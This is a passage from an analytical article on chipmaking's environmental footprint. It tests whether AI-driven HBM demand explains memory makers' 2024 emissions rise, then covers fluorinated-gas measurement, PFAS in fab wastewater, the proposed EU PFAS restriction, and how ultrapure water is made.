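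Until 2020, Samsung published a single emissions figure for chips, phones and household appliances, and interface assigned about 95 percent of it to chips, based on the split in later years. By this estimate, Samsung's chip division emitted 2.3 million tonnes in 2015, 7.3 million in 2021 and 3.5 million in 2023. It accounts for over 40 percent of the 29 companies' increase up to 2021 and nearly half of the decrease that followed, so a change in how Samsung counts its emissions can look like a trend in the whole industry.

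### Could AI explain the rise in 2024?

Hess and Nowicka suggest that demand for AI memory caused the upturn. Data centres bought more accelerators, which need HBM, so memory makers produced and stacked more DRAM, which took more etching and cleaning. The company figures seem to fit this explanation. SK hynix, which had 51 percent of the HBM market in 2024, had the largest increase in emissions, from 2.3 million tonnes in 2023 to 3.7 million in 2024. Emissions also rose at Samsung, which had 40 percent of the market, but hardly changed at Micron, which had 9 percent and no significant HBM business before February 2024.

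Etching and stacking are separate processes, although Hess and Nowicka treat them as one in their proposed mechanism. Most of the etching takes place while the fab is building each die, before the dies are stacked. A DRAM die stores each bit as an electric charge in a capacitor, a tall and very narrow structure formed in a deep hole. The fab etches these holes with fluorinated gases through a tough carbon mask. All DRAM requires this step, including the memory in an ordinary laptop.

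HBM dies also need deep holes for the vertical connections between them. Etching these holes and thinning the wafer add to emissions, but the fab does each step once per wafer, regardless of how many dies go into a stack.

Stacking begins after the dies are finished. SK hynix's method melts solder bumps between the dies and fills the gaps with a moulding compound, which takes heat and materials but no deep etching. A stack of 12 dies requires about 50 percent more etching than a stack of 8 because it contains 50 percent more dies, each with holes of the same depth. In NAND flash, the fab builds the memory cells on top of one another on a single wafer and etches through all the layers, so the holes get deeper as layers are added. One of the articles that Hess and Nowicka link to in their passage on etching is about NAND flash.

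A memory maker's emissions depend mainly on how many wafers it processes and how much gas escapes per wafer. Hess and Nowicka cite Micron's estimate that each bit of HBM takes the place of three bits of conventional memory. This makes HBM more emission-intensive per bit, but it also limits the effect on total emissions. A full fab that switches some of its wafers from conventional DRAM to HBM still processes the same number of wafers and adds only the etching for the vertical connections. AI demand raises emissions substantially only if it leads companies to restart idle equipment or build new fabs.

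HBM was also still a small product. Hess and Nowicka put it at roughly 5 percent of the DRAM market in 2024 and 10 percent in 2025. These are probably shares of bits, because if they were shares of revenue, HBM sales of 16 billion dollars in 2024 would imply a DRAM market of 320 billion, far more than its actual size. If HBM takes three times as many wafers per bit as conventional DRAM, 5 percent of the bits would take up about 14 percent of DRAM wafers, and 10 percent would take up 25 percent. Hess and Nowicka acknowledge that conventional DRAM was the main source of demand in 2024 and expect HBM's effect to show in the data for 2025 and 2026.

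Splitting the 2024 increase by company raises further doubts:

| Scope 1 (million tonnes CO2e) | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 2.3 | 3.7 | +1.4 |
| Samsung, chip division | 3.5 | 4.5 | +1.0 |
| The other 27 companies | 13.4 | 12.3 | −1.1 |
| **All 29 companies** | **19.2** | **20.5** | **+1.3** |

The South Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix account for more than the entire increase, because the combined emissions of the other 27 companies fell. Whether AI drove the rise therefore depends on why emissions rose at these two.

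### Samsung: a gas that was missing

Samsung did not include NF3 in its published emissions until the figures for 2024. This is a serious omission, as NF3 is usually a fab's main cleaning gas and the GHG Protocol covers it. Samsung Electronics (2026) now lists it separately, so it is possible to remove it and compare the remaining emissions:

| Samsung's chip division | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
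| Reported Scope 1 (thousand tonnes CO2e) | 3,522 | 4,489 | 4,390 |
| NF3 (thousand tonnes CO2e) | not counted | 1,245 | 1,541 |
| Scope 1 without NF3 (thousand tonnes CO2e) | 3,522 | 3,244 | 2,849 |
| Electricity use (gigawatt-hours) | 27,042 | 28,996 | 30,426 |

Excluding NF3, Samsung's direct emissions fell 8 percent in 2024 and another 12 percent in 2025, while its electricity use rose 13 percent over the two years. Emissions from the sources it already counted may have fallen more, because Samsung also added refrigerants, wastewater, leaks and some new gases to its calculation in 2024.

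Hess and Nowicka mention the NF3 change as a partial explanation for Samsung's increase, but the added NF3 also makes up 1.2 million tonnes of the 1.3 million tonne rise they report for all 29 companies. If Samsung released about as much NF3 in 2023 as in 2024, the corrected total for 2023 would be 20.4 million tonnes, and the industry's emissions would have barely changed.

The 2025 data offer a little more support for the hypothesis. Samsung's NF3 emissions rose by 24 percent that year, while its chip division's electricity use rose by only 5 percent. The cause could be more deposition per wafer, which requires more chamber cleaning, or more complete counting, since 2025 was only the second year in which Samsung published the figure. Its emissions of SF6 and HFCs fell by more than 40 percent, and total direct emissions also fell, although the memory boom continued.

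Samsung says its chip division avoided 17 million tonnes of CO2e in 2025, 72 percent of it, or about 12.3 million tonnes, by treating process gases. Another 3.1 million tonnes of fluorinated gases escaped, so on these figures treatment eliminated about 80 percent of the emissions that would otherwise have occurred. Samsung rates its newest catalyst at 97 percent, but had installed it in only a quarter of its large catalytic units by 2025 and plans to complete the switch in 2026. Older catalysts therefore explain part of the gap between 80 and 97 percent, and tools that are not connected to these units probably contribute too.

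Samsung has also begun to replace some etching gases. It has used a substitute for c-C4F8 since 2018, introduced one for CF4 in 2025 and planned one for CHF3 from 2026. Process improvements and alternative gases together made up only 5 percent of the savings in 2025.

### SK hynix: less fluorinated gas, more natural gas

SK hynix's increase is harder to dismiss, because it did not begin counting NF3 in 2024. SK hynix (2024) breaks down its emissions up to 2023 as follows:

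| SK hynix Scope 1 (thousand tonnes CO2e) | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 107 | 112 | 198 | 1,165 |
| Perfluorocarbons | 1,037 | 961 | 1,020 | 184 |
| HFCs | 236 | 254 | 253 | 43 |
| SF6 | 233 | 248 | 229 | 42 |
| NF3 | 952 | 981 | 1,161 | 848 |
| Nitrous oxide and methane | 147 | 73 | 82 | 56 |
| **Total** | **2,711** | **2,629** | **2,943** | **2,338** |

In 2023 SK hynix's emissions of fluorinated gases fell by 58 percent, while its carbon dioxide emissions rose almost sixfold, to half of its direct emissions. The carbon dioxide came from power generation, as the company started producing much of its own electricity from natural gas. Its gas use grew by 19.5 million gigajoules. Burning that much gas releases about a million tonnes of carbon dioxide, which matches the reported increase.

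This moved emissions from Scope 2 to Scope 1. The company's location-based Scope 2 emissions fell by 1.2 million tonnes in the same year.

The same thing may have happened again in 2024. Global Energy Monitor's *Smart Energy Center (Cheongju) power station* lists a 585-megawatt gas plant, wholly owned by SK hynix, that started up that year. The Asia Business Daily's *SK E&S LNG Power Plant Not Allowed* reports that SK hynix supplies its Cheongju fabs with heat and steam from its own facilities. If a plant of this size ran at 75 percent of capacity and emitted 0.37 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it would emit 1.4 million tonnes in a full year, equal to the entire increase in SK hynix's Scope 1 emissions.

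The plant may have run for only part of 2024, so this calculation makes the explanation plausible but does not prove it. A fall in Scope 2 emissions would support it. DitchCarbon's *SK hynix*, a page that compiles company disclosures, gives Scope 2 emissions of 3.8 million tonnes for 2024. That is well below the location-based figure of 5.0 million for 2023 but above the market-based figure of 3.1 million, so whether emissions fell depends on which method was used for the 2024 figure.

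If fluorinated gases had caused the whole increase instead, their emissions would have more than doubled within a year, from 1.1 to 2.5 million tonnes. Growth in memory production alone could hardly explain that without a major failure of abatement or another change in accounting. It is more likely that the company both processed more wafers and burned more natural gas. Only the part of the increase due to wafers is evidence for the AI hypothesis, though AI demand could still be an indirect cause of the rest if the company built the power plant to supply additional production.

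SK hynix's climate targets leave room for its emissions to grow. The company's *ESG Strategy Framework, PRISM* calls for holding Scope 1 and 2 emissions at their 2020 level until 2030, using market-based figures, and cutting emissions from process gases by 40 percent. By 2023, emissions of fluorinated gases were already 55 percent below 2020. If the second target refers to absolute emissions, the company would have met it seven years early. The first target excludes a fab in Dalian, China, that SK hynix bought from Intel.

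SK hynix reported that its exhaust scrubbers were 93 percent efficient in 2023, and its third target is to raise this to 95 percent by 2030. That would reduce the share of gas that gets through from 7 to 5 percent, a cut of more than a quarter.

### Micron: a weak control group

Hess and Nowicka see Micron's flat emissions as support for their hypothesis, since the company sold little HBM in 2024. But they also say that conventional DRAM was the main source of demand that year. If so, Micron's emissions should have risen too, because it made more than a fifth of the world's DRAM. Better abatement could have offset higher production, or Micron may have met some of the demand from stock.

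They expect Micron's emissions to rise in its next reports. Its HBM supply was sold out in the third quarter of 2025, and it has announced that it will stop selling memory for consumer PCs. Ending those sales mostly moves existing capacity from one product to another. An increase in emissions would therefore be more informative if Micron also published how many wafers it processed, and if its emissions per wafer stayed about the same.

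Revenue is a poor substitute for wafer counts in this industry because memory prices swing widely. Sales at Samsung's chip division rose 67 percent in 2024, but its electricity use rose only 7 percent. At SK hynix, sales fell 27 percent in 2023 while electricity use barely changed.

On the evidence so far, AI could plausibly be raising emissions in the years after 2024, but it explains little of the rise reported for 2024. Newly counted NF3 and SK hynix's use of natural gas could account for that entire rise.

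### How far to trust the companies' figures

A company's published emissions total can leave out a major gas for years, as Samsung's did with NF3. An outside auditor may not prevent this, because the auditor checks the data against standards and boundaries the company has chosen, usually without measuring the exhaust. The auditor of SK hynix's 2024 sustainability report gave it a "moderate" level of assurance.

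SK hynix's reported emissions of perfluorocarbons, HFCs and SF6 each fell by 82 or 83 percent in 2023, though these fluorinated gases serve different purposes and are not equally easy to destroy. The company's use of ultrapure water, a rough indicator of wafer production, fell by only 8 percent. A rapid expansion of abatement could explain part of the drop in emissions, but such similar percentages suggest that SK hynix also changed its emission factors or its assumptions about abatement.

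SK hynix publishes two figures for its 2023 emissions of fluorinated gases. The main table adds up to 1.12 million tonnes. The other figure, calculated for the American electronics ecolabel EPEAT with a more detailed IPCC method and measured abatement efficiencies, is 1.29 million tonnes. The 15 percent difference is about twice the 7 percent rise that Hess and Nowicka set out to explain.

### Measuring emissions from the air

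Atmospheric scientists can check such reports without relying on the companies. Stations on remote coasts and islands, many of them part of a network called AGAGE, regularly take in air and cool it to trap the trace gases. An instrument then separates the gases and identifies each by the mass of its fragments. It can detect less than one molecule of NF3 in a trillion molecules of air.

For the whole world, the calculation is a simple balance. If B is the mass of a gas in the atmosphere and τ its lifetime, then annual emissions are:

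E = ΔB + B/τ

ΔB is the increase over the year, and B/τ is the amount that breaks down, which is very small for a gas as long-lived as NF3. One part per trillion of NF3 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 12,600 tonnes, so an increase of 0.2 parts per trillion in a year means roughly 2,500 tonnes escaped somewhere in the world.

To find out where, scientists look at short peaks in the measurements. When the wind has passed over an industrial region, the concentration rises above the clean background. A weather model traces the air backwards and calculates how strongly emissions from each area on the map would affect each sample. This gives a set of equations:

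y = Hx + b

Here y is the list of measured concentrations, H the sensitivities from the weather model, x the unknown emissions of each area and b the background. Since the measurements are noisy and many different values of x would fit them, scientists usually start with an estimate, often from an inventory, and adjust it to fit the measurements better. The results are most reliable for regions that are often upwind of a station. They generally cannot separate the emissions of two fabs in the same city.

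*Nitrogen trifluoride in the global atmosphere* (Weiss, Mühle and colleagues, 2008) used early measurements of NF3 to estimate emissions of about 620 tonnes a year. That was around 16 percent of estimated production, well above what the industry had assumed, though the production estimate was uncertain. Since remote-plasma cleaning leaves so little of the gas unreacted, the excess must have come from other uses, poorly run equipment or leaks during production and transport.

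*Inverse modelling of CF4 and NF3 emissions in East Asia* (Arnold, Manning and colleagues, 2018) estimates from measurements at a station on Jeju Island that South Korea emitted about 600 tonnes of NF3 in 2015, plus or minus 70. For comparison, SK hynix's reported NF3 emissions for 2023 correspond to about 53 tonnes of gas, and Samsung's for 2024 to between 70 and 80 tonnes. Both companies' figures include fabs outside South Korea.

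The gap is wide enough to need explaining, but it does not prove that the memory makers under-report. The air measurements and the company reports cover different years, and abatement may have improved between them. South Korea also had large display factories, which use NF3 to clean much bigger chambers, and plants that produce the gas. A fair test would compare air measurements with reports from all of these sources for the same year.

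NF3 is still the easiest of the fluorinated gases to trace to electronics. CF4 and C2F6 are harder to trace, mainly because aluminium smelters also emit them. Smelters use carbon electrodes to pass a current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten fluoride. If the oxide runs low, carbon and fluorine react to form both gases. In *Quantifying aluminum and semiconductor industry perfluorocarbon emissions from atmospheric measurements*, Kim, Fraser and colleagues (2014) separated the two industries' emissions using the ratio of C2F6 to CF4, which varied with the industries in each region. They concluded that inventories had underestimated emissions from chipmaking between 1990 and 2010 and from Chinese smelters after 2002.

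The ratio of C2F6 to CF4 has become harder to use for telling chipmaking emissions from those of aluminium smelters. Fabs have moved from C2F6 to NF3 for cleaning, which has lowered the ratio in their exhaust and made it more like a smelter's.

Memory fabs use c-C4F8, but factories that make PTFE, the non-stick plastic known as Teflon, can also release it as a by-product. Mühle and colleagues (2022) linked the growth in global c-C4F8 emissions to PTFE production. A rise in atmospheric c-C4F8 is therefore weak evidence that memory fabs are etching more.

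National inventories do not resolve these questions, because they mostly use the same calculations as company reports. They also have gaps where chipmaking is concentrated. Taiwan is not a party to the UN climate convention and submits no inventory under it. The rules requiring developed countries to submit annual inventories did not apply to China or South Korea.

### Reporting by plant in the United States

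The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program offers more detail than company reports or most national inventories. Under its electronics rule, Subpart I, large fabs have reported their emissions to EPA for every year since 2011, and EPA publishes the results by plant and gas. This lets independent researchers see whether a plant's total rose because of NF3 or a gas boiler, an important distinction for SK hynix. EPA also uses the reports to calculate chipmaking emissions for the national inventory.

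In September 2025 EPA proposed to end the programme's requirements for most industries, including electronics, after the 2024 reports. The agency argued that the Clean Air Act does not require it to collect these data and that ending the programme would save companies money. Under the proposal, fabs would no longer have to submit plant-level data for 2025, the year when Hess and Nowicka expect HBM's effect to start showing.

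The direct loss of data on memory chips would be limited, since SK hynix and Samsung make theirs in Asia and Micron has most of its capacity there. But Micron is expanding in the United States, where the programme would have recorded its new fabs' emissions from the start. Company-wide reports are a poor replacement because they combine fabs in several countries, and what they cover can change from year to year. Air measurements could still detect a change in a region's emissions, but without plant-level reports it would be much harder to identify the factory responsible.

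## Wet chemicals and PFAS in a fab's cleaning steps and wastewater

Fluorine leaves a fab in its wastewater as well as its exhaust. Cleaning baths contain hydrofluoric acid, some lithography materials contain PFAS, and exhaust scrubbers wash the fluoride from destroyed process gases into the wastewater. The fab must also dispose of sulphuric acid, ammonia, solvents and polishing slurry. According to Hess, about half of the chemicals supplied to a fab are liquids and about 42 percent are gases. Hydrogen peroxide is the wet chemical in highest demand.

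### A wet clean, bath by bath

Fabs clean wafers before most furnace and deposition steps because dirt trapped under a new layer can ruin the circuit. No single liquid removes every kind of dirt, so a standard clean uses several in turn, with an ultrapure water rinse after each.

A mixture of sulphuric acid and hydrogen peroxide removes organic material, such as leftover photoresist. The two liquids form a stronger oxidiser, which turns the carbon in the resist into carbon dioxide. The peroxide leaves water behind, which gradually dilutes the mixture. The fab eventually has to replace the bath, although most of the sulphuric acid remains.

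A bath of ammonia and hydrogen peroxide in water removes small particles from the wafer. The peroxide oxidises a very thin layer of silicon, and the ammonia solution slowly dissolves this oxide, which loosens the particles on top. The particles and the wafer both tend to become negatively charged in the bath, so they repel each other and the particles do not settle again. Some fabs add a bath of hydrochloric acid and peroxide to dissolve traces of metal.

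Dilute hydrofluoric acid then strips off the thin oxide that has formed on the silicon:

SiO2 + 6 HF → H2SiF6 + 2 H2O

Removing oxide with hydrofluoric acid uses up very little of the acid. Removing one nanometre of oxide from one side of a 300-millimetre wafer dissolves about 0.16 milligrams of silicon dioxide and consumes about 0.3 milligrams of hydrogen fluoride. Nearly all the acid therefore leaves the machine unreacted. Waste per wafer depends mainly on how much liquid the machine uses and how often the fab replaces it. Machines that spray fresh chemicals on one wafer at a time avoid carrying dirt from wafer to wafer, but they can use more liquid than a bath that holds a whole batch.

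Finally, isopropanol helps dry the wafer. Water has a high surface tension and can pull narrow structures together as it evaporates. Isopropanol, which has a much lower surface tension, displaces the water before this happens.

Lithography and polishing add other liquids. The usual photoresist developer is a solution of tetramethylammonium hydroxide (TMAH), a strong base that is highly toxic on skin contact. Organic solvents thin the photoresist and remove it from the edge of the wafer. Polishing slurry contains fine particles, often silica, and after use it also contains material removed from the wafer, including copper. More advanced chips need more of all these liquids because the steps are repeated more often.

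### Where the liquids end up

Fabs collect the main types of liquid in separate drains, since mixing them can be dangerous and makes recovery harder.

| Waste stream | Usual treatment | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphuric acid with peroxide | Removal of the peroxide, then reuse in other industries or neutralisation | Dilute acid or sulphate salts |
| Ammonia | Reaction with sulphuric acid | Ammonium sulphate, a fertiliser |
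| Hydrofluoric acid | Addition of a calcium compound | Calcium fluoride sludge |
| Isopropanol and other solvents | Distillation or incineration | Recovered solvent, or carbon dioxide and water |
| TMAH developer | Recovery or breakdown by microbes | Recovered TMAH or nitrogen compounds |
| Polishing slurry | Settling and filtration | Sludge that may contain metals |

Neutralisation makes an acid harmless to pipes and rivers but creates new material. Treating 100 kilograms of hydrogen fluoride with lime produces 195 kilograms of calcium fluoride. If the sludge is half water, the waste weighs 390 kilograms, almost four times the weight of the original hydrogen fluoride. A fab that dries its sludge can therefore report much less waste than one that doesn't, even if both use the same amount of acid.

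Hess reports that fabs often treat wastewater on site but usually send solid waste to outside contractors. About 70 percent of the waste, including calcium fluoride, ammonium sulphate and silicon aluminium oxide, goes to other industries for reuse. Only a small percentage returns to chipmaking. Used acid may be clean enough to treat metal but far too impure for a wafer, and purifying it again takes energy and equipment.

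Reusing a fab's acid elsewhere doesn't reduce the amount of new acid the fab has to buy, but it can help the environment if the used acid replaces acid that another factory would otherwise have bought. In a life cycle assessment, the analyst has to decide whether the chipmaker or the buyer gets credit for this saving, so that it isn't counted twice.

### Has waste risen thirteenfold?

Hess found that the semiconductor industry's waste nearly doubled over eight years. Global production capacity grew by 69 percent over about ten years. If capacity grew at a steady rate, waste per unit of capacity rose by perhaps 20 to 30 percent. This estimate is rough because part of the increase in reported waste may come from more complete reporting.

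A headline in the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, *2nm advanced process waste surges 13x* (Huang, 2026), gives a much larger increase. The article reports on Techzone, a waste treatment company whose chairman, Chen Li-Li, says some chipmakers hire outside contractors to deal with their waste while others build "zero-waste centers" at their own sites. Techzone works with both groups, so it benefits from the impression that waste is growing quickly.

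An increase is plausible, since Huang attributes the growing demand for waste treatment to more frequent cleaning as production moves from 28 nm to 3 nm and 2 nm. But it is unclear what "13x" compares. If it compares all waste from 2 nm production in one year with the year before, the increase may mostly reflect fabs starting to make these chips in large numbers. If it compares the waste from a 2 nm wafer with that from a 28 nm wafer, it would reflect a remarkable change in the process itself.

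The second reading is hard to reconcile with the growth in the number of layers. Recent processors have more than 20 layers of copper wiring. If waste grew in proportion to the layers, a thirteenfold rise would mean that a 28 nm chip had only one or two, but chips had more than that long before 28 nm. Waste per wafer would have to grow considerably faster than the number of layers, though more cleaning per layer could account for some of the difference.

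Such a jump would eventually show up in industry totals. If 2 nm wafers made up 5 percent of world output and each produced 13 times as much waste as today's average wafer, total waste would rise by 60 percent. A direct test would require a chipmaker to publish the dry weight of each type of waste per wafer at both nodes. Without such data, the thirteenfold figure is unsuitable for estimating the burden of a 2 nm chip.

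*Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and its Chinese competitor SMIC produce the most waste per wafer. SMIC's processes are less advanced than TSMC's, so newer nodes alone cannot explain why waste differs between companies. Companies may also differ in how they treat waste and what they count as waste.

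### How much wet chemicals add to greenhouse emissions

Hess names wet chemicals alongside fluorinated gases as a main source of a fab's Scope 1 emissions, but the study's own breakdown does not support this. In that breakdown, fluorinated gases for etching and cleaning account for 85 to 90 percent of the emissions from chemical use and fluorinated heat-transfer fluids for the other 10 to 15 percent, which leaves almost nothing for acids, bases and ordinary solvents.

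The chemistry supports the same conclusion. Sulphuric acid, ammonia, hydrogen peroxide and hydrofluoric acid contain no carbon, and none is a significant greenhouse gas. Solvents contain carbon, but burning a kilogram of isopropanol releases only 2.2 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Burning about 7,900 kilograms of isopropanol causes as much warming over 100 years as releasing one kilogram of NF3.

Neutralisation can also release carbon dioxide. Treating 100 kilograms of sulphuric acid with limestone releases 45 kilograms of the gas. If the fab uses lime instead, it emits none on site, but the lime producer has already released the same 45 kilograms by heating limestone. These emissions are small either way, and using lime moves them from Scope 1 to Scope 3 without reducing them.

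Producing the chemicals causes more emissions than using them. Hess cites an estimate that chemicals account for 4 percent of chipmakers' upstream Scope 3 emissions, compared with 16 percent for process gases. Another analysis cited in the study put Scope 3 at 52 percent of the industry's total emissions in 2020, so producing the chemicals would contribute at most about 2 percent of the total. The share could be higher because companies leave out parts of Scope 3, but wet chemicals would be a major climate issue only if it were several times larger.

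Toxicity is a greater concern. Arnez-Jordan and colleagues cite research showing that only 29 percent of the chemical constituents in the surveyed chip workplaces had occupational exposure limits. Life cycle assessments that cover toxicity, such as one of Nvidia's A100 accelerator, require data on which substances a fab uses and releases.

### Where fabs use PFAS

PFAS are useful to chipmakers because the carbon-fluorine bond is very strong, which is also why they last so long in the environment. In many modern photoresists, light releases a small amount of acid, which makes the exposed area soluble. Fluorinated groups make this acid strong enough to work in tiny quantities. Other PFAS lower the surface tension of resists, coatings and rinses so these liquids spread evenly.

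These substances leave the fab by different routes. To coat a wafer, a machine drops resist on it and spins the wafer, which throws most of the resist off the edge and into the solvent waste. Contractors can burn this waste, and a hot enough incinerator can break down the PFAS in it. The rest of the resist later comes off in developer, stripping baths and rinse water, and some of its PFAS can reach the wastewater.

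Fabs also use solid PFAS. Their seals, valves, pipes and filters are often made of fluoropolymers, plastics such as PTFE that withstand hot acid and shed few impurities. Many heat-transfer fluids are PFAS too, and in 2024 Hess saw no PFAS-free alternatives to them.

Only some of the process gases are PFAS. The EU's proposed restriction uses the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) (National Law Review, 2026). A substance counts as a PFAS if it has at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom (CF3 or CF2) with no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine attached.

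| Gas | GWP over 100 years | PFAS? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SF6 | 24,300 | No | Contains no carbon |
| NF3 | 17,400 | No | Contains no carbon |
| CHF3 | 14,600 | No | Its only carbon atom is attached to hydrogen |
| C2F6 | 12,400 | Yes | Fully fluorinated carbon |
| c-C4F8 | 10,200 | Yes | Fully fluorinated carbon |
| C3F8 | 9,290 | Yes | Fully fluorinated carbon |
| CF4 | 7,380 | Yes | Fully fluorinated carbon |

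The three gases outside the PFAS definition have the highest GWPs in the table. A fab could therefore comply with a PFAS ban by switching to gases that cause more warming per kilogram. Whether the switch would increase its emissions depends on how much gas escapes, as it did when fabs replaced C2F6 with NF3.

A fab that stopped buying PFAS gases would still emit some PFAS, because CF4 forms as a by-product of other gases, including NF3. CF4 is also hard to destroy. Industry data cited by Hess show that it made up 11 percent of the fluorinated gases that fabs consumed but 32 percent of their emissions from these gases. NF3 made up 70 percent of consumption and 22 percent of emissions.

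### Finding PFAS in wastewater

The calcium treatment for hydrofluoric acid does not remove PFAS, because calcium captures free fluoride ions, while the fluorine in PFAS stays attached to carbon. A fab can therefore meet a strict fluoride limit and still release PFAS. It can capture PFAS with activated carbon, ion-exchange resins or fine membranes, but then has to destroy the PFAS they collect. Short-chain PFAS are often harder to capture than long-chain ones, which weakens the benefit of chipmakers' earlier switch from longer-chain to shorter-chain PFAS, described by Hess.

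Fluoride also complicates PFAS measurement. A test for total fluorine would mostly detect fluoride from hydrofluoric acid and scrubbers, so the laboratory has to separate the organic fluorine first. A targeted test can measure individual PFAS at very low concentrations, but only if the laboratory knows which ones to look for and has a pure sample of each for comparison. Water may therefore contain other PFAS even when a targeted test detects none.

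Suppliers often keep the ingredients of their chemical products secret, so even the fab may not know everything in a product it uses. In a survey cited by Arnez-Jordan and colleagues, 33 percent of the chemical products used in chip workplaces contained at least one trade-secret ingredient. If a study tests for 30 common PFAS and reports low levels, the result is an upper limit for those 30 substances and provides little information about any others.

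PFAS concentrations can also look reassuringly low because fabs use so much water. According to Hess, a large fab uses 38 million litres a day. If it discharged that much water with one microgram of PFAS per litre, it would release about 14 kilograms of PFAS a year. Diluting the water further would lower the concentration but not the mass released. For substances that accumulate in the environment, studies should therefore report the annual mass as well as the concentration, ideally alongside the mass of PFAS the fab bought.

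### The proposed EU restriction

On 13 January 2023, authorities in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed restricting PFAS as a group under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law. Two committees of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) assessed the proposal. The Committee for Risk Assessment examined the dangers and completed its opinion in March 2026. The Committee for Socio-Economic Analysis weighed the costs and benefits and adopted its opinion on 19 November 2026, which ended ECHA's evaluation, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*.

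The restriction is not yet law. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that the European Commission plans to present legislation in early 2027. Member states must then vote on it, according to EEB's *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”* (2026).

The chip industry argues for an exemption mainly because it lacks substitutes for PFAS. Hess reports industry estimates that replacing PFAS will generally take from 15 to more than 20 years, while replacing those in heat-transfer fluids will take from 8 to more than 14 years. Replacing one resist ingredient may require changes to the developer, the rinse and the etching recipe, which existing fabs cannot always make. The time estimates come from a 2023 study for the US industry association's PFAS consortium. The industry knows its processes best, but it also has an interest in long deadlines.

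The restriction could also push chip production out of the EU. A fab in the EU could no longer use PFAS, but a company could still import a chip made with PFAS elsewhere if the finished product contained less than the permitted concentration. Chips made with PFAS in the photoresist could well meet that limit, because the fab removes the resist from the wafer. The EU would then lose production without reducing global emissions, even though it wants to raise its share of world chip output from about 10 to 20 percent.

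The main reply to this case comes from the RAC, which holds that no safe level of exposure to PFAS can be reliably established, according to White & Case's *Europe’s PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward* (2026). Continued releases add to an environmental stock that is extremely difficult and costly to remove, if removal is possible at all. The RAC therefore recommended a ban after an 18-month transition. Apart from certain rules that apply across all sectors, it supported exemptions only for protective equipment, so none specifically for chipmaking.

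The SEAC accepts time-limited exemptions where the costs of a ban would outweigh its benefits. The sectors it assessed include electronics and semiconductors (ECHA, 2026). In its draft opinion, the SEAC did not consider a lack of alternatives enough to justify an exemption. It also wanted to know how much PFAS the use releases and what a ban would cost. Reliable wastewater measurements are therefore more useful to chipmakers than general statements about how essential chips are.

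The two committees agree on fluoropolymers, which industry wanted to exclude. The RAC acknowledged limited evidence that the polymers themselves are mobile or toxic, but pointed out that their production and disposal release other PFAS. PTFE production, for example, has been linked to rising atmospheric c-C4F8. A seal that releases very little during its years in a fab may still have caused emissions at the chemical plant.

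Spare parts pose a smaller problem. The proposal would allow PFAS in replacement parts for up to 20 years, but the SEAC wants the definition of a spare part to exclude consumables. A chipmaker would need to know whether a seal it replaces every few months is a spare part or a consumable.

#### Exemptions and their conditions

The proposed exemptions last 5 or 12 years after the 18-month transition. White & Case reports that the SEAC considers these periods rather arbitrary but accepts them on practical grounds. According to the National Law Review, most exemptions would run for the longer period, 13.5 years in total, and the law is likely to be published in 2029 or 2030. These exemptions would then expire between 2042 and 2044. The industry estimates that substitutes will take 15 to more than 20 years, which means 2038 to beyond 2043 if counted from 2023. Many substitutes could therefore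 be ready in time, but the slowest might not. If the law came into force in 2027, when White & Case expected it to be adopted, the exemptions would end two or three years earlier.

The conditions of an exemption may matter as much to chipmakers as its length. The RAC wants every industrial site still using PFAS to have a management plan that identifies the substances, justifies their use and includes monitoring results. It also wants users of fluorinated gases under an exemption to monitor and report their emissions. The management plans would help laboratories choose the right tests for a fab's wastewater, but suppliers would have to disclose some ingredients they now keep secret. In its draft opinion, the SEAC could not conclude whether the benefits of these measures would justify their costs.

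The rules would also need enforcement. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) reports that a third of member states do not check compliance with the PFAS restrictions already in force under chemicals law. A fab's management plan would be of little use in a country where no authority checked it against the fab's wastewater.

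## Ultrapure water: how it is made, used and recovered

Besides the acids, solvents and slurries used in wet cleans, much of what runs down a fab's drains is the ultrapure water that rinses them off the wafers. Anything dissolved or suspended in this water can stay on a wafer when it dries.

Impurities in the water damage chips in different ways. A particle can bridge two wires or block an etch, and a common rule is that any particle wider than half the smallest feature is dangerous. Metals such as iron and copper let current leak through the silicon. Fabs implant boron to change how silicon conducts, so stray boron can alter a transistor. Dissolved oxygen oxidises bare silicon, and silica leaves spots.

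SEMI, the trade association for chipmaking equipment and materials, defines the quality of ultrapure water in a standard called F63. Typical limits for advanced chips are:

| Property | Typical limit |
|---|---|
| Resistivity at 25 °C | about 18.2 megohm-centimetres |
| Organic carbon | below 1 microgram per litre |
| Dissolved oxygen | 10 micrograms per litre |
| Particles larger than 50 nanometres | fewer than 200 per litre |
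| Silica | 50 nanograms per litre |
| Each common metal, and boron | below 1 to 10 nanograms per litre |
| Bacteria | fewer than 1 colony per 100 millilitres |

One nanogram per litre is one gram in a million cubic metres. Resistivity measures how poorly water conducts electricity, and dissolved ions lower it. Even pure water conducts slightly because a few of its molecules split into ions, so its resistivity cannot exceed 18.2 megohm-centimetres at 25 °C. A tenth of a gram of table salt in a million litres lowers the reading measurably. Particles and uncharged organic molecules hardly affect resistivity, so they need separate limits.

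### Purification step by step

Most fabs start with municipal drinking water. According to a 2017 draft guide from SEMI, treatment usually begins with steps that protect the membranes used later in the process. Filters remove silt, activated carbon removes chlorine and other oxidising agents, and softeners or added chemicals prevent scale. A heat exchanger evens out seasonal changes in water temperature, which would otherwise affect the flow through the membranes.

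In reverse osmosis, pumps press the water through a membrane that holds back most salts, silica and organic molecules. The plant continuously drains these off in a stream called the concentrate. Many fabs send the purified water through a second set of membranes. Boron is particularly hard to remove because at neutral pH most of it is boric acid, which has no charge and passes through the membrane. Operators can add a base to give the boric acid a charge, but above pH 9 more sodium gets through.

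Dissolved gases also pass through these membranes. A degasser draws them out with a vacuum, often across a different membrane that lets gas through but not liquid. Removing carbon dioxide makes the next step easier because the gas forms ions in water.

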